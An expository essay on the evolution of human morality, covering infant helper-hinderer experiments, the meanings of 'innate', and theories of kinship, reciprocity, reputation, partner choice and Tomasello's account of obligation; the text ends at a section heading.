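# The evolution of the moral sense and whether infants show that morality is innate

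## What a moral sense is, what "innate" means and how babies are tested

The moral sense is the capacity to judge acts as right or wrong and people as good or bad, and to feel bound by those judgments. Adults in every known culture have some version of it, although cultures disagree about which acts are forbidden and what should happen to offenders. Evolutionary theorists ask what natural selection contributed to this capacity, while developmental psychologists ask what children already have before their first social experiences and what they learn from them. Since 2007 much of the debate has been about experiments on babies, because an attitude that appears before anyone could have taught it may be inherited.

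In a typical experiment, a six-month-old sits on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden shape with eyes tries to climb a hill and fails. Sometimes a second shape pushes the climber up, and sometimes a third pushes it down. After several rounds, an experimenter offers the baby the helper and the hinderer, and the baby reaches for the helper. The baby may approve of helping, but it may simply want a helpful companion for its own benefit, or it may have liked watching something go up. Even real approval might be learned rather than innate, since other people have fed, lifted and comforted the baby several times a day since birth.

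### Helping, liking and judging

People can help without judging anyone, and they can like a helpful person without thinking that an unhelpful one has done wrong. Infants may well have some of these capacities without the others.

Infants help others and react to their distress early, but neither behavior involves judging anyone. Around the first birthday, infants commonly hand back a pen that an adult has dropped and can't reach. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, trace this to a wish to join in what others are doing. An infant who helps on one trial may well keep playing during the next, even though helping would take almost no effort, and in the same period infants hit and kick more, sometimes for no apparent reason. Infants react to others' distress even earlier. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, describes a 1971 experiment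 in which newborns cried more at a recording of another newborn's cry than at white noise or a computer-made cry. The newborns may have been crying from their own distress, but in a later study six-month-olds often leaned toward a crying peer or touched it.

A preference for the helper comes closer to judgment, because it seems to depend on how one character treated another. But a preference is relative, as Dahl and Killen point out. A baby that prefers one puppet may still find the other acceptable. Infants also favour some puppets over others for reasons unrelated to morality, such as the puppets' taste in food.

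It is easier to tell that a child thinks someone acted wrongly when the child can talk. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025) describes a kindergartner who complained that her teacher had favourites. When her father asked why the teacher, as the boss, should not have them, the girl thought about it and answered that the other children would feel bad. She was holding the person in charge to a standard, and her reason concerned other people's welfare. Similarly, *Moral Development* (Dahl and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that most three- and four-year-olds say hitting would be wrong even where no rule forbids it and adults have given permission.

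Whether a baby has a moral sense depends on the definition. *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (Hamlin, 2013) defines it broadly, as a tendency to see some actions and people as good and worth rewarding, and others as bad and worth punishing. Hamlin, a developmental psychologist who ran many of the puppet experiments, divides what cooperation requires into goodness (concern for others, and helping them even when it means a sacrifice), evaluation (identifying and disliking uncooperative people) and retribution (punishing them, or supporting those who punish them). A reliable preference for helpers is a form of evaluation, so a six-month-old who has it already has part of a moral sense. Dahl and Killen define morality more strictly, as prescriptive norms about others' welfare, rights, fairness and justice. By that definition, the same baby has only a precursor to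 morality.

Some of this dispute is about words. In *What We Do When We Define Morality* (2023), Dahl argues that unstated definitions make disputes in the field intractable, because theories that claim to explain "morality" concern different things. Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It*, reply that a definition fixed too soon would exclude part of what people moralise. Whatever the definition, it remains a factual question whether the later judgment grows out of the early preference or the child builds it from other materials. Hamlin argues that infants have a "moral core", a set of evaluations that emerge without specific moral experience, last through life and constrain later learning. This claim is more modest than saying that babies have the whole adult capacity. Surian and colleagues, who are sympathetic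 to it, grant that preferences and expectations need not involve any sense of obligation, and that obligation is very hard to test in infants. An infant's reach for the helper is therefore at most evidence of a component of the moral sense, or of something it grows from.

### Five meanings of "innate"

The word "innate" is just as confusing, because it has several meanings and people easily shift from one to another. It can mean that a trait is present at birth, that it isn't learned, or that it develops reliably across a wide range of environments (biologists call such traits canalized). It can also mean that the trait belongs to a mechanism specialised for one domain, such as faces or language, or that natural selection favoured it.

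A newborn's preference for its mother's face meets some definitions of "innate" but not others. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, describes an experiment that offered babies a few hours old a choice between looking at their mother and looking at a stranger. Babies who had seen very little of their mothers showed no systematic preference, but a few hours of exposure were enough to establish one. The preference appears very early and presumably develops in nearly every baby whose mother looks after it, but it is learned, since a baby's genes do not specify what its particular mother looks like. The learning may depend on an unlearned mechanism specialised for faces, and selection may have favoured that mechanism because a baby that recognises its caregiver is safer, but each of those claims would need its own evidence.

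Conversely, some knowledge may develop through maturation long after birth, without learning. Carruthers adds in *Innateness in Mind* that innate traits can be altered. Bitter tastes repel babies without any training, for example, but people learn to enjoy them. After considering the alternatives, Carruthers takes "innate" simply to mean unlearned, and defines learning as any process that extracts information from input according to a set of rules. On this definition, early appearance, universality and a plausible evolutionary function are evidence that a trait is innate, strongest in combination, but they are not part of what "innate" means.

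Dahl and Killen doubt that the word "innate" is useful at all. They argue that every trait develops through an interplay of genes and environment, and that almost any social contact counts as morally relevant experience, so an infant deprived of all such experience "would not develop at all." This is a good objection to equating innateness with development in a vacuum. It has less force against a narrower definition, on which a moral evaluation is innate if the child does not learn its content from experience. A baby needs food and company to develop anything, but researchers can still investigate, though with great difficulty, whether it learns from that care that helping is good.

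### How researchers question someone who cannot speak

Most of the experiments begin with habituation. A researcher shows a baby the same event repeatedly, ending each trial when the baby looks away for a set time, typically two seconds. The baby looks for less time as the trials go on, and once its looking time falls below a level fixed in advance, the researcher shows something different. If the baby then looks for longer, it has noticed a difference. This method can show, for instance, that ten-month-olds tell causal events from non-causal ones, but it cannot by itself show which of many visible differences caught the baby's attention, or whether the baby cared. In the helper experiments, habituation is mostly preparation. The baby watches helping and hindering in alternation until its interest wanes, which gives it time to take both in.

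In manual choice tests, infants choose between two characters by touching one. Salvadori and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, used the box scenario, in which a puppet struggles to open a transparent box with a rattle inside. An experimenter first showed each infant how the box opened and took out the rattle. The infant then watched the puppet shows until it habituated, and chose between two puppets. Parents kept their eyes closed during the shows and the choice so that they could not steer the baby. In the 2007 hill experiment, the experimenter who held out the two characters did not know which had helped, and recorded the one the infant touched first.

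Each infant usually chooses only once. A baby with no preference will touch the helper half the time, so a single reach is almost no evidence of what that baby prefers, and only the proportion across a group is informative. If 16 indifferent babies each choose once, 12 or more will pick the helper about 4% of the time by luck. A true rate of 75% could arise because every baby mildly prefers the helper, or because half of them firmly prefer it and the other half grab at random. Repeated choices by the same infant would help to separate these cases. Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues (2017) took repeated measures in *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others*, and their results led them to question the reliability and validity of the single choice. Some babies also provide no usable data. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015), Hamlin kept 48 infants and excluded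 30, of whom 15 were too fussy and five chose neither puppet.

Three-month-olds cannot reach for things, so researchers show them the helper and the hinderer side by side and time how long they look at each, a method called preferential looking. Woo, Tan and Hamlin (2022) report in *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core* that three-month-olds looked longer at the helper than at the hinderer in the hill scenario, and longer at a neutral character than at the hinderer. Paulus regards this as the least controversial of the looking methods, because a claim about visual preference stays close to what the researcher measured. Interpreting longer looking as liking requires a further assumption, which does not always hold. Surian and colleagues describe 15-month-olds who heard words of praise while facing a fair and an unfair character, and looked longer at the unfair one, apparently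 because the praise did not match. Equal looking is also hard to interpret, since the baby may see no difference between the characters or may see one and prefer neither.

Violation-of-expectation experiments also measure looking time, but they use it to test what infants expect. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) takes as a model an experiment in which 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to join a large circle until they habituated. The experimenters then removed the barrier. In one test event the small circle went straight across, a movement the infants had not seen before. In the other it jumped as before, although nothing was in the way. Infants looked longer at the unnecessary jump. If they had been responding to the novelty of the movement, they would have looked longer at the straight path, so researchers usually conclude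 that the infants took the circle to have a goal and expected it to go there efficiently. The difference disappeared in a control condition where the barrier had never been in the way.

What infants expect is different from what they approve of, as their responses to the hill show suggest. According to Woo and colleagues, infants looked equally long at helping and at hindering, as though neither surprised them, but then reached for the helper. Ten-month-olds did look longer when the climber approached the hinderer, which suggests that they expected the climber to share their preference. Researchers also can't tell from an infant's surprise where the expectation came from, as Margoni and colleagues point out. In one of their examples, infants of seven and a half months are surprised when a box stays balanced on a narrow support under its middle, although this is physically possible. The infants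 are applying a mistaken rule, which they will revise within months.

Paulus wants psychologists to abandon the method because a scene with several moving characters contains more features than anyone can control, and researchers must guess which of them an infant is following. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. The best quantitative evidence on the dispute comes from Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, who pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants. Unexpected events lengthened looking by about 0.29 of a standard deviation, and merely new sights by about 0.24. Habituation was associated with a stronger response to new sights but not to unexpected events. Surprise therefore seems to be more than a reaction to visual change, though one of two tests suggested that weak results had gone unpublished.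 The studies concerned objects and goal-directed agents, so they do not show what infants find surprising in a scene of helping.

### From a reach to an inheritance

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) argued in a few lines that infants' preference for helpers supports the view that social evaluation is a biological adaptation. Spelled out and extended to morality, the argument has four steps.

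1. Infants have a bias toward characters who help others over characters who hinder them.
2. The bias is moral in content: it responds to the helping and hindering as such, and it evaluates the characters for them.
3. The bias is unlearned.
4. Humans inherited it because it served the ancestors who had it.

Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. The bias may not exist, or may be much weaker than the first studies implied. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) found in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 49.34% of infants chose the helper when 37 laboratories ran the hill experiment together. Without the bias, there would be less evidence for inherited morality, but that would not show that children learn morality from scratch, because an unlearned capacity might mature later or appear in other ways.

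Even if the bias is real, it could be a liking for upward movement or for a character that would make a useful companion. Preferences in any single scenario need not reflect a moral core, as Woo and colleagues accept, so researchers vary the scenarios and replace the struggling puppet with an inanimate object.

A bias with moral content could also be learned. Six-month-olds cannot yet move about by themselves, but other people have already helped or thwarted them when they wanted something. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that infants might extend the pleasure and displeasure they felt then to strangers on a stage. Younger babies have had less time to learn this way, but any baby tested has had some experience.

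An unlearned moral bias could be an adaptation, a trait that exists because it raised the reproductive success of ancestors who had it. It could also be a by-product, a side effect of other evolved traits such as the ability to recognise others' goals. To decide between these, we need to know what ancestors stood to gain by sorting their neighbours into good and bad, and we cannot learn that from experiments on babies.

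## Kinship, reciprocity, reputation and the choice of partners

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. Hale explains in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* that Darwin was answering Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, who had denied in 1869 that selection could account for human morality.

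### How social instincts become a conscience

Darwin starts from the instincts of social animals, which enjoy company, feel some sympathy for their companions and help them. Monkeys pick thorns out of each other's fur, and Darwin retells a report of an old male baboon that walked back among a pack of dogs to fetch a stranded youngster. These instincts are always present, but hunger or fear may be stronger for a time. An animal that soon forgets what it did does not suffer for giving in, but a human still remembers after the hunger has passed and become hard to imagine, when sympathy and the wish for other people's good opinion are still unsatisfied. For Darwin, this dissatisfaction is remorse, and conscience is the resolve to act differently next time. Language then lets the community express what it expects of each member, and habit makes obedience easier.

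Darwin illustrates this with swallows, which in late autumn sometimes leave their chicks to die in the nest because the urge to migrate has overcome the urge to feed them. If the mother could not stop picturing the chicks after arriving in the south, he wrote, she would feel an agony of remorse. She presumably cannot picture them, so she has no conscience. Darwin calls a being moral only if it can compare its past and future actions and approve or disapprove of them, so he does not count a dog as moral for dragging a child out of the water.

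On Darwin's account, natural selection produced the social instincts, and conscience arose when memory and intelligence were added to them. Conscience may therefore be partly a by-product. Its content is not fixed. Darwin suggested that if humans lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Communities also supply much of the content. He described a man in Western Australia who grew thin and restless because a magistrate had stopped him from killing a stranger to satisfy his duty to his dead wife. Darwin nevertheless rejected the philosopher Alexander Bain's view that each person acquires the moral sense during their lifetime. In a footnote reproduced in the blog post *Darwin Against Utilitarians* (2009), he called this view "extremely improbable" on the theory of evolution.

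Darwin found the social instincts themselves harder to explain. A man who would die rather than betray his comrades, he observed, "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature", so the brave and faithful should become rarer within a tribe. He suggested several reasons why they might not. People would learn to help others from the "low motive" that those who help usually receive help in return, and their children might inherit the habit. Praise and blame would be a much more powerful stimulus. Tribes with many loyal members would also defeat tribes with few, which is an argument about selection between groups. Biologists have since abandoned the idea that children inherit their parents' habits, but Darwin's remarks on returned favours and on praise anticipated two of the main modern theories.

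### Kin and repeated exchange

Modern theorists state the puzzle in terms of the cost of helping to the helper, *c*, and its benefit to someone else, *b*, both measured in fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives formulas for a population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If the benefit is 3, the cost is 1, and 51 of 101 individuals help, a helper averages 0.5 and a non-helper 1.53, so helpers become rarer in each generation until none remain. Yet the population would average 2 if everyone helped and 0 if no one did. Selection lowers everyone's fitness unless something directs the benefits of helping back towards helpers, or towards copies of their genes.

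Selection can favour helping relatives because they share genes. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, states that this can happen when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the probability that the two share a given gene by descent, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, selection can favour helping a brother, for whom *rb* is 1.5, but not a cousin, for whom it is 0.375. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used the same arithmetic when he joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

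Hamilton's rule explains much of parents' devotion to their children. But as Baumard, André and Sperber point out in *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), parents favour their own children at the expense of other people's, whereas fairness can require people to give something to a person whose welfare they don't care about. A judge who acquitted her son because he was her son would be following a powerful evolved motive, and most people would say that she had done wrong.

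Unrelated individuals can also gain by helping each other in turn. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, showed how selection could favour this despite the temptation to take help and give none. The probability of another encounter, *w*, must exceed *c*/*b*, which is one third with the numbers above. Suppose that two individuals help each other for as long as both keep it up, with an even chance of meeting again after each encounter. Each can expect two encounters and gains 3 − 1 = 2 from each one, for a total of 4. A cheat gains 3 at the first encounter and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops helping. If the chance of meeting again is only one in five, individuals who keep helping can expect 1.25 encounters and a total of 2.5, so cheating brings the larger gain.

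The strategy in this example is essentially tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, but a single accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations. According to Nowak, a more generous version does better when players make mistakes. It forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, or two times in three with the same numbers.

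Animals can reciprocate without anything we would call a moral sense. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe a 2008 experiment on flycatchers, small birds that gather to drive owls away from their nests. Each of 32 pairs could help neighbours that had previously helped it or neighbours that had failed to. Thirty pairs helped the neighbours that had helped them, two stayed at their own nest, and none helped the neighbours that had failed to help.

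Humans have much richer feelings about favours, and Trivers tried to explain these feelings by what exchange requires. Liking someone gives people a motive to start helping. Gratitude tells them how much to give back, since it grows with how much the giver gave up and how much the receiver benefited. But someone who goes on liking an ungrateful friend will go on giving, to his own loss. Indignation makes him stop giving and threaten the cheat with worse. It can be far out of proportion to the offence, which makes sense if many small acts of cheating over a lifetime would add up to a large loss. A cheat who is found out risks losing all future favours from that partner. If he feels guilty enough to make amends and avoid cheating again, he may save the relationship.

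Cheats can exploit these emotions by faking remorse, so people become suspicious and look for signs that it is sincere. Trivers explained trust, suspicion and some forms of hypocrisy in this way. Later theorists have modelled the evolution of guilt through the behaviour it causes. Emotion Researcher's *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* lists the effects such a model needs to include: people who anticipate guilt hold back from wrongdoing, and people who feel it apologise, give presents, accept punishment and sometimes punish themselves.

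Trivers's derivation is ingenious, and it explains details that a general appeal to "social instincts" does not, such as why gratitude depends on the giver's sacrifice. But he began with familiar emotions and found a use for each, and children might instead learn those emotions from being thanked, scolded and forgiven. His theory also concerns dealings between two parties, so it explains why people are angry with someone who cheats them, but not why they are angry with those who cheat strangers.

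### Reputation

In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), the zoologist Richard Alexander made indirect reciprocity central to the evolution of morality. Under indirect reciprocity, third parties return help that the recipient never repays, because helping gives the helper a good reputation. *The moral consequences of social selection* describes Alexander's view that nomadic foragers do not keep balanced accounts between pairs of people, and that someone who helps a band member in dire need assumes others in the band will later do the same for the helper.

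Nowak, who developed a mathematical model of indirect reciprocity with Karl Sigmund, compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. In the basic model, two individuals meet at random and may never meet again. One can help the other, and some of the population observe what happens and may tell the rest. Cooperation can evolve only if the probability of knowing someone's reputation, *q*, exceeds *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the recipient gains. Suppose that the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, that everyone except cheats helps unless they know the other to be a cheat, and that each individual has one chance to give and one to receive per round. Members in good standing then gain 2 per round. A cheat gives no help and receives it only from those who have not heard about the cheating, so it averages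 1.5 if half of them have heard, which is less than the others gain, but 2.4 if only a fifth have heard, which is more.

Indirect reciprocity makes gossip important, because people have to follow, remember and pass on news of dealings they took no part in. Nowak suggests that selection for these abilities helped shape human language and intelligence. Other animals show simple forms of indirect reciprocity, but only humans seem to practise it in full.

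The model also comes closer to morality because observers have to distinguish justified from unjustified refusals to help. If they lowered their opinion of everyone who refused, a person who refused a known cheat would lose standing, even though such refusals keep cheats in check. Observers therefore have to consider whom the person refused and why, and the system works much better if they all apply the same standard. Partners who simply repay each other don't need to make this distinction or share a standard.

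### Partners who can leave

Reciprocity and reputation can explain why people share, but not why a half share seems fair and a tenth insulting. Baumard and colleagues think partner choice can explain this. Partner choice is selection that arises because individuals choose whom to cooperate with and leave poor partners. They contrast it with partner control, as in tit-for-tat, where two individuals can't change partners and can only respond to cheating by cheating in return.

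Baumard and colleagues use the example of the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish, its clients, but sometimes cheats by eating their mucus instead. A cheated client swims off to another cleaner, and cleaners behave better when a potential client is watching. Baumard and colleagues stress that the client need not want to punish anyone, since its only gain is the better service. But the lost business still harms the cleaner that cheats. They compare the process to sexual selection. Just as peahens' preference for showy males produces showier males, people's preference for reliable partners should produce more reliable people over many generations.

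The argument about fairness depends on outside options, or what each person could get elsewhere. Suppose two people who hunt together bring home 12 kilos more meat than they would separately, and one of them is strong enough to dictate the split. If the weaker hunter has nobody else to work with, even one kilo is better than nothing, and she should accept 11 to 1. Now suppose there are many other possible partners, every pair gains the same 12 kilos and everyone has the same opportunities. The average share elsewhere must then be 6. If she would lose the equivalent of half a kilo by finding a new partner, she should refuse anything below 5.5, however strong the other hunter is. As that loss shrinks, the split approaches 6 to 6.

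Unequal contributions lead to unequal shares by the same reasoning. Suppose that one hunter works three days and the other works one, again for a joint gain of 12 kilos. If they divide it equally, the first earns 2 kilos a day and the second 6. The first would do better to leave and take the one-day role with three different partners. Only a split of 9 to 3 gives both of them 3 kilos a day, so that neither has a reason to leave. A gifted hunter can also expect a larger share, because she makes any partnership more productive and so has better alternatives.

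Shares proportional to contribution help distinguish this theory from its rivals. Theorists have also derived fair division from empathy, spite, random drift and how populations are spread out in space. However, Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, observe that the models treat fairness as equality. Nobody yet knows whether these models can produce proportional shares.

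Our ancestors may or may not have had enough choice of partners, but modern foragers do move around. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, one party to a quarrel often leaves, and Inuit who disliked someone would pitch their tent at the far end of the camp or join another settlement. Baumard and colleagues also quote an ethnographer of the Chenchu in India, who wrote that a difficult man usually had two or three other groups to join and might find that none would keep him for long. They take this as evidence that public opinion could force people to behave. It also shows how few alternatives a person could have. With two or three other groups, and relatives in only some of them, leaving is hard, and the model then allows quite unequal bargains.

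People choose partners partly for their fairness. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (2016), Raihani and Barclay had participants choose between partners who differed in wealth and generosity. When both partners were equally fair, participants typically chose the richer one. Between a rich, stingy partner and a poor, fair one, they favoured the fair one, especially if wealth was liable to change. However, *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* (2020) found that, for children, a partner's fairness did not make up for inefficiency. The willingness to put fairness first may thus depend on age, or on how much the chooser gives up.

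### What the games show

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. Yet across hundreds of experiments, the vast majority of offers are between 40 and 50% of the total, according to *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (2023). In the dictator game, the other player cannot reject the division, and many people still give something away.

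Baumard and colleagues argue that players in games of this sort are trying to share costs and benefits impartially, as if they had agreed on terms beforehand. Money that an experimenter hands out belongs to neither player, so an equal split seems right. When players have worked for the money or shown skill, they divide it partly according to effort and talent. Simple generosity does not easily explain this, because a generous person has no obvious reason to give less to someone who did less. Learned local rules about pay and property could explain it better, and the games cannot exclude this possibility. An ultimatum proposer may also offer 45% because a lower offer might be refused.

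Critics of theories based on mutual advantage point to three facts: people cooperate anonymously, they help others who have never helped them, and they pay to punish. Baumard and colleagues reply to the point about anonymity that competition to be chosen as a partner can favour a genuine concern for fairness. A person who was fair only when observed would have to work out each time whether anyone might find out, and a single mistake could lose them years of cooperation. Other people are also fairly good at reading motives. In one study, 122 pupils from six school classes played an anonymous dictator game and then, without advance warning, guessed what their classmates had done. Their guesses were better than chance, and most accurate for friends and for classmates they disliked. The more generous pupils also tended to be friends with one another.

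The second fact is less of a problem. Helping first is a good way to show what kind of partner one would be, and the duty to help has limits that look like the terms of a bargain. People may feel that they owe a beggar a few coins, but not half of their wealth. Punishment is harder to explain by partner choice, since a client fish that swims away has already solved its problem. Baumard and colleagues point out that people want the penalty to be in proportion to the crime, which suggests that they want to restore a fair balance. But that explains how much people punish better than why they punish even when it leaves them worse off.

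The psychologist Felix Warneken raises two further objections in his commentary *From partner choice to equity – and beyond?*. He thinks evidence from other primates broadly supports the approach but doesn't fully explain why human moral thinking is so different. Baumard and colleagues attribute much of the difference to abilities that other great apes lack, including language and a more developed understanding of other minds. If so, partner choice needed those abilities before it could produce morality. Warneken also thinks that setting merit aside to help the needy is essential to human fairness. A theory of mutual help can explain why people feed someone who is hungry this month and will hunt again next month, but it has more difficulty explaining why they feed those who will never be able to contribute.

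### From cooperating to judging

Explaining cooperation is not enough to explain morality. Baumard and colleagues note that plants and bacteria cooperate, and nobody thinks these organisms have a moral sense. The researchers also concede that their theory does not by itself explain why people feel guilty about stealing or outraged at unfairness to others. Intelligent sociopaths could keep partners without such feelings, just by calculating when concessions would benefit them.

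Their answer, that genuine fairness is safer than calculated fairness, fills part of this gap. It explains why selection would favour people who care about fairness for its own sake. The evolutionary benefit explains why the motive exists, but it isn't what the person has in mind, just as hungry people want food and are not thinking about survival. This matters because, as Alexander wrote in an earlier paper, the concept of morality implies self-sacrifice, even though many moral acts do not require any. But someone could care about sharing equally the way others care about music, without thinking that people who don't share are doing wrong.

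Partner choice is also too broad to explain moral judgment. A good partner must be able and willing, and participants in Raihani and Barclay's experiment cared about partners' wealth as well as their fairness. A forager who wants meat should leave a clumsy hunter as readily as one who hides part of the catch, yet people resent only the second. Trivers's account of indignation may explain the difference, because anger can make a cheat more willing to share but cannot make a clumsy hunter more skilful. If so, blame comes from trying to change partners' behaviour, which the pure form of partner choice leaves out.

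People can judge a division unfair even when partner choice would produce it. A newcomer with no friends, or an injured woman whom nobody else will take in, has poor alternatives, so the model implies that she will accept very little. Many people would call such an offer exploitation. Baumard and colleagues could reply that selection shaped our sense of fairness to suit typical conditions, in which most people had similar alternatives, and that we now apply it to everyone. That is plausible, but the theory then depends on how similar people's alternatives actually were, and the evidence about that is indirect.

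Indirect reciprocity comes closest to moral judgment, because it requires people to judge how others treat each other and to agree on what counts as an excuse. But a person could track reputations without feeling bound by the same standards. Darwin attributed that feeling to remembered social instincts and public opinion, while several later theorists have looked for its origin in the demands of living in groups.

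### What the theories predict for infants

In the puppet experiments, the helper does nothing for the baby, so Hamilton's rule and Trivers's theory, which concern relatives and partners in exchange, give little reason to expect the baby to care. Indirect reciprocity and partner choice do give a reason, because watching how others treat third parties is a good way to find a reliable partner. If infants prefer helpers and this preference is an adaptation, reputation and partner choice are the likelier explanations for why it evolved.

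However, none of the theories specifies the age at which the preference should appear. Babies might benefit from knowing which people around them are dependable, or the ability to evaluate partners might be useless until children begin to choose playmates. Failing to find the preference in infants would therefore be only weak evidence against the theories.

Partner choice theory is equally compatible with infants who only want a useful companion. Such infants should also favour characters that are merely competent. If they instead distinguish unwillingness from inability, their preference would be closer to a judgment of character. The theory also implies that children should come to expect rewards to match contributions, and researchers have tested for this expectation in infants too.

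Concern for one's own reputation should develop later than the evaluation of others. A child can prefer one puppet to another without knowing that anyone is evaluating her, but she cannot try to look good until she understands that others judge her. Leipzig University psychologists Leon Li and Sebastian Grüneisen reviewed studies of children and great apes in an article published in November 2026. According to idw's *New analysis shows that even young children want to be seen as morally good* (2026), they conclude that cooperation develops in two stages, both in human evolution and in each child. Children first cooperate with particular people they know from direct experience. Later they cooperate with their group as a whole, including members they may never have met, and want to see themselves as good members who follow its norms.

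This sequence fits the step from direct reciprocity to reputation, but a review of behavioural studies cannot establish that evolution followed the same order as child development. Li also leaves open whether children follow norms because they respect them or because they want to protect their reputation. To find out, researchers would have to observe children who are sure that nobody will ever know what they did.

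## Group living, obligation and punishment

A child may share her sweets because she likes the other child, or because she feels she has to. Tomasello (2020) points out in *The moral psychology of obligation* that this sense of obligation is a peculiar motive. It pushes people to do things they would rather not do, and they feel guilty if they resist it. The obligation is often to a particular person. If I promise to help you move house and don't turn up, you have a right to complain, and I owe you an apology or an excuse. Partner choice may explain why people want to be fair, but they can set that desire aside when they want something else more. Other theorists have tried to explain the sense of obligation itself.

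### Hunting stags together

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with great apes, thinks obligation began with joint work. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) starts from the Stag Hunt, a situation in game theory. Two people are each hunting hares when they see a stag, which neither can catch alone. Suppose a hare is worth 1 and half a stag is worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so she should leave her hare only if the chance that the other will join her is better than one in three. If the hare is worth 2, the chance must be better than two in three, so people who give up more to cooperate need to be surer of each other.

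Chimpanzees don't seem to check that a partner will cooperate. In a laboratory version of the Stag Hunt, two chimpanzees each had mediocre food, then saw better food that they could get only by giving up the first and working together. When a partner was present, they went for the better food 90% of the time, without signalling to the partner or looking round a barrier to see what it was doing. This works well enough in the wild, where a chimpanzee that leaves a fig tree to join a failed monkey hunt loses very little. Tomasello and colleagues suggest that human ancestors came to depend on collaborative hunting and gathering, perhaps about 800,000 years ago, and that such optimism then became too risky. Our ancestors would have had to agree on a goal before giving up their alternatives, and then keep to it.

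People who depend on each other for food also have a selfish reason to keep each other alive. Tomasello and colleagues express this with a variant of Hamilton's rule, *sb* > *c*, in which *s*, the helper's stake in the recipient's welfare, replaces relatedness. If the benefit to the recipient (*b*) is 3 and the cost to the helper (*c*) is 1, the stake must exceed one third. The recipient only needs to go on hunting, which is in the recipient's own interest, and doesn't need to return the favour. However, if several people depend on the same hunter, each would prefer that someone else help, and the formula does not solve that problem.

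For Tomasello, people become obligated to each other by agreeing to work together, not merely by having a stake in each other's survival. Two people who make such an agreement form a "we", with roles that either could fill and standards that apply to whoever fills them. If one of them slacks, the other can protest on behalf of the partnership, and the slacker has to take the protest seriously because she accepted the standard herself. Protest also gives her a chance to improve before her partner leaves, a step that pure partner choice lacks.

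Agreements between hunting partners end with the hunt and bind nobody else. In the next stage of Tomasello's account, which begins about 150,000 years ago, modern humans lived in tribes made up of many bands and competed with other tribes. They now had to work with people they had never met. Someone who fished, cooked and spoke in the customary way was probably a member of the tribe and knew what to do, so conformity became a sign of trustworthiness. The tribe came to resemble one large joint project, with norms that applied to every member. A person who enforced a norm acted on the group's behalf, and Tomasello thinks this is why moral rules seem impersonal and objective.

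### What three-year-olds owe each other

Tomasello's main evidence comes from young children. In a 2011 experiment by Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello, pairs of three-year-olds pulled in some rewards together, and one child ended up with more than the other, apparently by luck. The unlucky child often remarked on it ("I only have one"). About three-quarters of the time, the lucky child handed over enough to make the shares equal. Tomasello reports that children almost never evened up the rewards when they had worked separately, side by side, or had done no work. Chimpanzees in a similar experiment let their partner take food equally often whether or not they had worked together.

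The lucky children did not give away more than was needed for equality, so joint work did not simply make them feel generous. But they may have been applying a rule learned from adults about sharing what you make together, and we can't tell from their sharing whether they felt obliged to share. Experiments on broken commitments test obligation more directly. In one, an adult proposed a game, the child agreed to play, and the child was then tempted away by a more attractive game. Most three-year-olds acknowledged that they were leaving. Some asked permission or apologised, while others hesitated and looked anxiously at the adult. Two-year-olds did not do this, and neither did three-year-olds who had been playing with the adult without an agreement.

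Children also protest when a partner breaks a commitment, but not when the partner doesn't know what to do. They tend to state a general requirement ("One must pull on the rope") rather than make a personal complaint. By about five, they can invent rules for a new game and impose them on newcomers. Preschoolers enforce conventions only on members of their own group, but they object when anyone, including an outsider, harms a member of that group.

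Tomasello concludes that children feel obligations first to partners and then to their group. An experiment by the psychologist Marjorie Rhodes gives some support to the claim about groups. She introduced three- and four-year-olds to two invented groups, the flurps and the zazes. The children expected flurps not to harm other flurps, and thought it less bad for flurps to harm zazes. However, they did not expect flurps to help each other more than they helped zazes. If the children had simply thought that members of a group are nicer to one another, they should have expected more help as well as less harm.

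Almost all the children in this research came from Western or similarly rich, educated societies, and Tomasello accepts that the account cannot be considered universal until researchers have followed children elsewhere. The account holds that obligation to a group's norms begins only after the third birthday, so he says that cultural differences in children's moral behaviour before then would count against it. There are few data on this, partly because toddlers in many small-scale societies are very shy with adults.

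### Killing the bully

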